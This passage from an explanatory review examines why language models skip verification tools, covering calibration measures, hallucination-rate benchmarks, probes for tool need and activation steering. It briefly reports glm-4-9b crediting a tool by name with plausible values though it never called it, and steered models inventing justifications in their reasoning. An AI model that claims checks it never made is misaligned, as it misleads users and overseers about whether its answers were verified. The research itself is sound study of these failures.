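| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

In 18 of the 19 models in Soni's study, failing to call a tool was more common than ignoring its results and inventing details combined. In Kale's study, most wrong answers came after a search. These results are compatible because Soni's tools always find the answer when called. When a check is easier to carry out, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from not attempting it.

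All 19 models made valid tool calls on most of the questions that needed them, so they were able to call the tools but did not always do so when instructed. Some of the missing calls may still reflect a lack of ability, because Soni's category includes any response without a valid, executed call, even if the model tried to make one but formatted it badly. Ignoring a tool's result may also be reasonable in some cases. A careful analyst might not repeat a reported share price that looks badly wrong.

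Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on almost every control question but failed to make a valid call on a fifth of the questions that needed one, so a high rate of tool calls does not show that a model checks well. Another model, glm-4-9b, made no tool calls on the questions that needed them, but several of its answers credited a tool by name and gave plausible values. A reader who saw only those answers would have thought the model had checked.

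### How much an instruction to check can do

The most favourable case is a run in Bronder's earlier paper, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026). Claude Opus 5 had a tool for verifying an assignment and a prompt that invited it to use the tool. It called the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer each time. Bronder did not run matching conversations without the invitation, so the run doesn't show that the invitation caused this result.

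Small changes in wording can change whether a model calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B often called a tool when asked to "write" a function but could switch to answering in text when asked to "discuss" it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model was equally able to call the tool in both cases. The switch may be partly sensible, though, since someone who asks to discuss a function may not want anything run.

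General instructions to verify have helped only modestly on programming tasks. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested seven models on fixing real software bugs. Adding such an instruction to the system prompt raised the success rate by an average of 3.9 percentage points, with changes for individual models ranging from −2.3 to +12.6. Asking the model in the user's message to recheck its work before finishing lowered the average by 0.3 points. These figures measure how many bugs the models fixed, not how often they checked. A model that already tests its work has little to gain from being told to, so a small improvement doesn't show that it is bad at checking.

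Improvement after an instruction to verify can also be misleading, because the instruction often gives the model a second attempt at the problem. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) therefore compares verification with a plain second run with access to the same evidence. Only an improvement over that second run can count as evidence that the instruction helps. Bronder uses an empty lookup result for a similar purpose.

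Even when models follow an instruction to check, they may accept bad evidence. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave six models corrupted tool results and told them to resolve conflicts between results by making more tool calls. The instruction reduced adoption of the corrupted information and largely preserved accuracy when the tools worked. But the models still adopted 70% of the corrupted search results and 30% of the corrupted results from running code. The models may lack skill in judging evidence, or a different instruction might have worked better, since telling them to compare the results reduced adoption further for search.

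### More reasoning can mean less checking

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found that a model can check less when it writes out its reasoning before acting. They used Qwen3-8B as a coordinator that could send work to helpers for web search, programming and reading files. Turning on the coordinator's reasoning cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1.

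Much of the reduction was beneficial. On 198 graduate-level science questions, tool calls fell from 72 to 5 while accuracy rose from 42.4% to 58.6%. On competition mathematics, calls fell to zero and accuracy rose from 20% to 55%. The system still searched heavily on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Reasoning seems to have replaced many calls that the model did not need, which is consistent with the rule for when a check is worthwhile.

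In individual cases, reasoning both helped and hurt. Without reasoning, the coordinator often stopped at a plausible guess from memory. With reasoning, it could plan a series of searches and confirm the answer, but it sometimes answered without a lookup it needed or concluded that a source was inaccessible without trying to open it. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which reasoning reduced needless tool calls but led models to skip more of the needed ones. An evaluator who tests a model only at its highest reasoning setting could therefore underestimate how readily it checks.

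### A tool can also suppress a correct answer

Giving a model a tool can change its answers even when it doesn't use the tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions each, first with no tool and then with a related tool that could not help. For example, a model might have a tool for looking up the current weather when asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The models got 2,945 of 3,000 answers right without a tool, but 1,056 of those were no longer correct when the tool was available.

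Needless tool calls do not always explain most of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% while calling the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. With no tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer.

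The test added four sentences to the system prompt, explaining that tools are optional and do not restrict the model's general knowledge. For questions that need the tool, the last column of the table gives the share on which each model called it, before and after the addition.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool | Correct, unneeded tool and instruction | Calls when the tool is needed |
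|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 64.4% | 85.8% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 93.8% | 99.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 93.4% | 98.2% → 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 83.6% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% → 72.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% → 89.8% |

The instruction recovered most of the lost answers, so the models clearly already had the knowledge. It caused missed tool calls mainly in GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, which hardly needed it, so developers would do better to test a model for the problem before adding such an instruction. The study ran each question only once per condition, and a Gemini model judged all the answers, but losses this large are unlikely to be noise.

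The result also makes it harder to measure whether a model needs a tool. An evaluator who turns search off and finds that a model reliably answers certain questions may conclude that it doesn't need search for them. But some models will fail to give the same answers once search is back on.

Ke and colleagues argue that stricter prompts and added reasoning both change how often a model calls tools overall, but don't help it identify which questions need a call. For example, an instruction meant to stop GPT-OSS 20B from making needless calls also stopped many useful ones. To call a tool only where it helps, a model needs information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

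## Does the model know when its own answer is unreliable?

Under explanation (b), the model that named the wrong clerk had no useful estimate of how likely its remembered answer was to be right. Researchers usually study such estimates by measuring calibration, which is close to but not exactly what we want to know.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

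ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in bin *i*, *N* is the total number of answers, *a*ᵢ is the bin's accuracy and *p*ᵢ is its average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about county clerks from memory:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

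This kind of overconfidence can make a model skip searches it should do. If checking gives the right name 90% of the time and a wrong answer is as bad as having to do ten checks, the model should search whenever its memory is less than 80% reliable. Going by its own confidence, it would search on the 40 questions in the lower bin and skip the other 60. But it gets only 75% of those 60 right, so it should search on them too.

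The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be small or large. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that the older GPT-3.5 assigned a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table got 67 questions right. If it had reported a confidence of 0.67 every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. If it had instead reported 0.95 for every right answer and 0.85 for every wrong one, its ECE would be very poor, at about 0.31, but a cut-off at 0.9 would separate all the wrong answers from the right ones.

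A separate measure, the AUROC, captures this ability to discriminate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Explanation (b) is mainly a claim about poor discrimination. If a model's confidence is too high overall but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the model has the information it needs to decide when to search. If it still doesn't search, (c) may be the better explanation.

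### Three places to look for confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from what it states, or from its activations.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model computes for the next word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" directly measures the model's confidence in option B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions, because the model may divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to the same question and use another model to group them by meaning. If 70% of the replies name Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7.

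Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, as Kale did. Linear probes read confidence from activations.

These readings can disagree because they measure different things. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write an answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. If every document in the training data names the old clerk, the model may give that name in 100 replies out of 100. Its confidence by this measure would be 1, even though every reply would be wrong.

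A model's statement of confidence is itself generated text, and it might not draw on the same information as the answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly identified brown, fibrous coal as lignite, but answered that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model answered that it did not know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. A model's activations may therefore indicate doubt even when it states that it is sure, as explanation (c) requires.

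### What models could learn to predict about themselves

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they could see the lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, partly because the models chose that option too rarely. They were better at comparing the listed answers than at recognising when none was right.

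Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the same predictor did better on arithmetic (0.93), but it was not far above chance on mathematical word problems (0.62) or on supplying the last word of a passage (0.61). Training on a wider range of tasks raised the figure for word problems to 0.75. The predicted chance of success also rose when the prompt included a document that contained the answer.

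These experiments changed the model's weights, so they show that a model can learn to estimate its own reliability, but not that an ordinary model already does. The predictor may also have learned which questions are hard for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

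The predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. A model that acted on such estimates would search too often, so poor calibration doesn't always lead to checking too little.

### What post-training changes

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning, a method that shifts the model towards outputs that earn a high score. In a brief experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated. But applying the same adjustment to every question, to flatten the models' probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. This adjustment never changes which option is most probable, so the training seems to have inflated the models' confidence without destroying the information behind it. OpenAI's technical report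 on GPT-4 (2023) also found that post-training worsened calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose a reason why base models are better calibrated than post-trained ones. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions, which base training rewards. We should therefore expect training to remove the error, as long as the model can estimate before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. Post-training optimizes for other goals, so it may not preserve this calibration.

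Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated. A model may be unable to predict where its reasoning will lead, which would also help explain why the probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did worse as models reasoned at greater length. The theory is less secure than the experiments because only one of its three steps has a full proof.

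Developers can correct a model's confidence scores after training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this using the pre-trained model, without changing the chatbot's weights. Such a correction could help outside software decide when to run a search, but it wouldn't make the model itself search more often.

### How a familiar name can produce an invented answer

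Activations also partly explain how a chatbot can confidently answer a question when it doesn't know the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) broke activations down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features responded to people or films the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it couldn't. Artificially strengthening these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar names or, as an earlier version of the paper reports, invent details about unfamiliar ones.

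Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes research that found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name left the default active, and the model said it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppressed the default and the model answered "Basketball".

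This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had partly suppressed the "can't answer" response, and the model guessed a plausible paper from his field. When the researchers weakened the familiarity features enough, the model refused to answer.

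The evidence for this comes from a few prompts and one model. The researchers often had to change the features far beyond their natural levels, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism. The examples gave the model no search tool, so they don't show whether the same features affect tool calls.

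Still, the mechanism could apply to the county clerk example. Suppose a famous trial kept the county in the news for years, so the model has read a great deal about the county but has never seen the clerk's name. The county's familiarity would suppress the "can't answer" response, and the model would make up a plausible name. If this is common, invented answers should cluster around moderately well-known subjects.

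In the original example, the model does remember a real clerk, and the name was correct until last year. Familiarity with the subject doesn't show whether the answer is reliable here either, because a model can have read a lot about a county without knowing who won its latest election. In both versions, the model has a signal for whether the subject is familiar but none for whether its answer is reliable, so it doesn't catch its mistakes. This is a form of explanation (b). *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of four Polish models, also treats familiarity with a name and the reliability of the answers as separate questions.

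### Hard questions and the 86% figure

Without search, Kale's models were fairly well calibrated on facts tied to a date. The best-known recent figures for harder questions come from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Its *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models without tools on 6,000 specialist questions in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells them that saying they don't know, or need a tool, is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model grades the answers.

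The test doesn't ask for confidence, so it can't produce an ECE. It reports a hallucination rate instead:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The denominator excludes every question the model answered correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly.

In late 2025, only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, got 39% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on only about 22% of all questions.

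The 86% figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), which also gives the model's accuracy as 57%, the highest of any model at the time. That leaves 43% of questions without a right answer, and 86% of 43% is about 37%. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from the same week confirms this arithmetic, since it gives GPT-5.5 an index of 20, and the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The same two pages allow a comparison with other models:

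| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

(The shares for the other two models follow from their hallucination rates and indices, and are approximate.)

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 86% figure alongside the model's 57% accuracy. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* claimed that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one, apparently by dividing 86 by 57. The two percentages have different denominators, and the correct ratio is 37 false answers to 57 correct ones, or about 0.65.

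A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it doesn't give more wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined, which is 30/50, or 60%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 30/35, or 86%.

A high hallucination rate doesn't prove poor calibration either. Counting only answers that were simply right or wrong, GPT-5.5 was right about 61% of the time. A model that always answered with that accuracy, and always stated a confidence of 0.61, would be perfectly calibrated and have a hallucination rate of 100%. A low rate also doesn't prove good judgment. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have abstained on nearly every question it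 couldn't answer.

Some newer models can clearly tell their reliable answers from their unreliable ones. In the October 2026 revision of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. It was therefore right on over 90% of the questions it answered. If it had abstained at random, it would have done about as well on the rest, but no model gets more than 68% of the whole test right. So it must be abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% right, the highest on the test, has a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. It seems to have learned more facts than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also to answer more often when it lacks the relevant fact.

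These figures probably overstate how often models make false claims in ordinary use. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, and the grading can be strict. For example, giving a software version as "1.5" counts as wrong when the reference answer is "1.5.0". The revision also removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from April.

### How much under-checking this could explain

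Moderate overconfidence probably explains only the less harmful cases in which a model fails to check. Suppose again that a check gives the right answer 90% of the time and that a wrong answer is as bad as having to make ten checks. The model should then check whenever its memory is less than 80% reliable. If it overestimates its reliability by ten points everywhere, it will wrongly skip the check only when its memory is between 70% and 80% reliable. Each of those mistakes is, on average, no worse than making one extra check. The model would still check a question that it gets right 20% of the time, because it would estimate its reliability at 30%.

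The serious mistakes occur where confidence is high and accuracy is close to zero, and a good overall ECE can hide them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. It gets 90 of 95 ordinary questions right and all five questions about newly elected clerks wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, so its ECE is zero, even though it was 90% confident in every wrong answer about clerks. This may have happened on the time-sensitive questions for which Kale's models didn't search. To find out, an evaluator would have to measure confidence on those questions separately, before any search.

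Poor calibration can't explain failures in which the model already expressed doubt. Mistral Small abstained on news questions instead of searching, and Qwen3-32B wrote that a missing value could change the answer but didn't look it up. More accurate confidence would not obviously have helped in either case. The models seem to lack a connection between expressing doubt and calling a tool, and researchers have begun to look for one with probes that predict whether a model needs a tool.

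## If the model registers that it needs a tool, why does it still answer?

Under explanation (c), the model has information that the name it remembers for the clerk is doubtful, but it gives the name anyway. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* that most bad decisions about tools arise this way. Their evidence is the most detailed available for (c), but it is much stronger for arithmetic than for facts.

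### Needed calls and actual calls

Cheng and colleagues had each model answer every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of words. If at least one answer was wrong, they counted the model as needing a tool for that question. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model called it.

The four models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. The number before the "B" is the approximate number of weights in billions. The two question sets were 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 numbers, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The table gives shares of all questions in each set.

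| Model | Arithmetic: missed calls | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: total mismatch | TruthfulQA: missed calls | TruthfulQA: needless calls | TruthfulQA: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 17.9% | 13.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 15.9% | 14.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% | 32.8% |

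The total mismatch therefore includes needless tool calls, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails to check. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic were needless uses of the calculator. Llama-3.2-3B had the opposite problem and made no call on 1,559 of the 2,085 arithmetic problems for which it needed one. Qwen3-8B also erred in both directions, overusing the calculator but skipping more needed searches than it made needless ones.

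The total also gives equal weight to missed calls and needless ones. In seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, never calling a tool would have lowered the mismatch rate. Qwen3-4B, for example, needed a search on 31% of the TruthfulQA questions, so never searching would have cut its mismatch rate from 41.8% to 31%. That would be a terrible policy if wrong answers did much more harm than searches. Distinguishing a reluctance to call tools from poor choices about when to call them requires a signal-detection analysis of the same counts.

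Some of the missed calls were probably sensible. A model that gets a question right 97% of the time still has a 26% chance of at least one error in ten runs, and a calculator would hardly improve its answers. The standard also gets stricter with more runs. When Cheng and colleagues went from five runs to fifteen, the average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26% to 35% across the models. Some needed searches would not have helped either, since a search about a popular misconception may well return the misconception. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses need and benefit separately.

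### Two probes and the angle between them

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one of two labels depending on whether the total is above a threshold.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They trained the probes on 70% of the questions and tested them on the rest. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the more common answer.

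On arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 in many middle and late layers of most of the models. On TruthfulQA, it did so in far fewer places, mainly in the Llama models near the end of the question. The action probe scored above 0.4 almost everywhere on both sets. So the activations clearly indicate whether the model is about to call a tool, but less clearly whether it needs to, especially for factual questions.

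A probe's weights also define a direction, in the sense that shifting the activations that way raises the probe's total. If **w**ₙ holds the weights of the need probe and **w**ₐ those of the action probe, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (**w**ₙ · **w**ₐ) / (|**w**ₙ| |**w**ₐ|)

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular, so a shift along one does not affect the other probe's total. In the two Qwen models, the directions partly overlapped in earlier layers on arithmetic. But they were nearly perpendicular in all four models in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model selects the first token of its reply. Cheng and colleagues think this explains why models can register that they need a tool and still fail to act on it.

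We would expect a cosine near zero from the behaviour alone, because needing a tool and calling one were only loosely related in these models, and two probes trained on loosely related labels usually point in different directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found cosines of 0.32 to 0.64 between the directions for calling different tools, though it derived them by another method. A cosine near zero is therefore good evidence that the two probes have little in common, but it does little to explain why.

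### Where the errors arise

To locate the errors, Cheng and colleagues checked whether each of the two 8B models needed a tool for each question, whether the need probe indicated that it did, and whether the model called one. In by far the largest group of errors, the probe was right but the model's action did not match it. Many of these mismatches occurred where the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so borderline cases do not explain them.

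They then used the probe to control the model, a method called probe-guided decoding. On held-out questions, software forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated a need and blocked the call otherwise, which cut mismatches by 35% to 77%. The last column below gives the approximate mismatch for a model that never calls a tool, calculated from the full question sets.

| Model and questions | Mismatch before | Mismatch with probe | Reduction | Mismatch if it never called |
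|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% | 28% |

Because the software makes every call follow the probe, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. The probe works on new questions, and it does better than never calling a tool in all four rows. But for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, removing the calculator would have produced most of the improvement.

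These figures also limit how many errors can have come from a failure of recognition. On TruthfulQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B was wrong on 19.9% of questions. Even if all of those were also mismatches, the probe was right for the other 10.6 points of the original 30.5, or at least 35% of the mismatches. The same calculation gives at least 45% for Llama-3.1-8B. On arithmetic, the minimum is 77% for Qwen3-8B and 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. The held-out results therefore support the claim that most errors arise after recognition for arithmetic, but they do not settle it for factual questions.

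The tracing suggests a higher share for TruthfulQA, but that figure appears to include the questions Cheng and colleagues used to train the probe. A linear probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can fit almost any labels on the roughly 570 training questions, so its correct predictions on them, even confident ones, are weak evidence that the model registered anything.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

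A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its decisions. You could distinguish 21 + 59 from a calculation with thirty numbers by length alone, without knowing how good you are at arithmetic. The model's activations also contain the problem's length, and the probe may be relying on that. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that arithmetic problems often look as hard as they are, whereas the wording of a factual question gives little clue to its difficulty, and this may be why the probe does worse on TruthfulQA.

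One way to check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) made this comparison for a different choice, whether a model intervenes or holds back. When the model answered without reasoning first, a probe predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. A similar gap for a probe that predicts tool need would be far better evidence that the model registers its own unreliability.

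TruthfulQA is also the set that most resembles the question about the clerk. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it in all ten runs, just as it may repeat the former clerk's name. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, both questions need a search, but the model's activations may contain no uncertainty for a probe to detect.

To test whether the action direction affects tool use, Cheng and colleagues shifted the two 8B models' activations along it, at several strengths, on questions where the models had made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool. On arithmetic, this corrected at least 94.5% of the wrong choices. On TruthfulQA, it removed at least 97% of needless searches and produced 98.4% of the missed searches for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 66.2% for Qwen3-8B. The action direction therefore affects whether the model makes a call.

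The researchers did not steer along the need direction, because no output directly shows that the model recognizes a need, and they accept that the need probe's result "remains correlational". But one could still shift the activations along that direction and count the tool calls. If calls increased, the information the probe reads would probably have some influence on the decision. This seems to be the most useful experiment missing from the study.

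### Asking the model outright

Cheng and colleagues also asked the models to state, yes or no, whether they needed a tool before answering. These stated judgments were much worse than the probes, with an MCC between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, three models scored between −0.04 and 0.19, and Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need a tool for any of the 817 questions, though it needed a search for 228 of them.

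The models then mostly acted on their stated judgments. Their tool calls contradicted those judgments on 2% to 20% of arithmetic problems and 0% to 36% of TruthfulQA questions. Asking for a judgment changed whether a model made a call on 18% to 49% of questions. So a written judgment does tend to influence the tool call, but the judgment itself is poor. This does not fit well with a gap between knowing and doing, because the information the probe detects seems to be missing from the model's statements too.

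Part of the difference may come from the question. A model that gets nine answers out of ten right could reasonably answer that a tool isn't "necessary", while Cheng and colleagues would count it as needing one. A yes-or-no answer also hides differences in degree. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability it assigned to "No". Using this probability to decide when to call a tool gave 87.1% accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task. Using a probe instead gave a modest improvement, to 90.4%, with the same number of calls.

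*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a gap between judgment and action that can be detected without a probe. Across ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it, the models were good at judging whether an action was appropriate when asked about it in isolation, but did worse when they had to carry out the task themselves, often because they investigated too little or acted too early. Carrying out the task also required finding the evidence, so some of the shortfall may be a lack of ability, as in explanation (a).

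### Replications and reasoning models

The study by Sun and colleagues comes closest to a replication. They tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights on 18 types of task, including calculation, factual lookup and tracing computer code. They counted a model as needing a tool for a task if it failed without one. Probes predicted this need before the model began its reply, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues also conclude that models register when they need tools but fail to act on it.

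The models Sun and colleagues tested mostly called tools they didn't need, the opposite of the fault in the clerk example. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. The hard tasks included trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented people and events, which a probe might well recognise from the wording. At one setting, a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the need probe with about the same number of calls. Sun and colleagues accept that their results don't show that the need probe is independent of such cues. On six existing sets of factual questions, AUROCs fell to between 0.64 and 0.84, even for probes trained on those sets. Both studies therefore find a weaker signal on factual questions.

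Cheng and colleagues repeated their probing on Llama-3.1-70B. The need probe scored at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and at 40% on TruthfulQA. At the last layer and token, the cosines were −0.018 and 0.026. This larger model thus has similar geometry, but they did not report its mismatch rates or trace its errors. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose activations outside researchers cannot examine.

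Cheng and colleagues place the decision at the first token of the reply, before any written reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the decision may be largely settled before a reasoning model can use its written reasoning to consider whether its memory is reliable. In two reasoning models on two tests, probes applied before any reasoning was written predicted whether the model would call a tool, with AUROCs above 0.9.

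At the strongest setting, steering along the identified direction changed the decision about whether to call a tool in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and whether the steering was meant to add or remove calls. The model often made up a justification for the change in its written reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

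These probes predict only what the model will do, so they support Cheng and colleagues' action probe but not their probe for whether the model needs a tool. Not all decisions form this early. When Ke and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, a probe for needless tool calls had an average precision of 0.083 before the reasoning and 0.676 at its end, where 1 would be perfect. Before a model in *Why2Speak* reasoned, it showed little sign of whether it would intervene, beyond what the text already indicated. In these models, a prompt or further training might still change the decision at the reasoning stage.

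### A missing link or an overriding default

Suppose that the model does register a need. There are still two ways to read its failure to call. To put them simply, let *s* be how strongly the activations indicate a need, *g* how much influence that signal has on the decision, and *b* how far the model leans towards calling a tool regardless of need. The model makes a call when

*b* + *g* × *s* > 0.

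On the first reading, *g* is close to zero, so the signal exists but has almost no effect on tool calls. The model lacks a skill because it has never learned to use what it registers. On the second reading, *g* is positive, but *b* is so negative that the signal rarely outweighs it. The model can act on the signal, but it has a disposition to answer by default.

The two readings predict different patterns of searching when the default changes. Suppose *s* runs from 0 to 4 across a set of questions, *g* is 1 and *b* is −5. The model then never searches. If an instruction such as "searches are free" raises *b* to −2, the model will start to search on the questions where *s* is above 2, which are the ones that need it most. If *g* is zero, the same instruction might make the model search more, but the extra searches would be unrelated to need. An evaluator could raise *b* gradually and see which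 questions the model starts to search on first.

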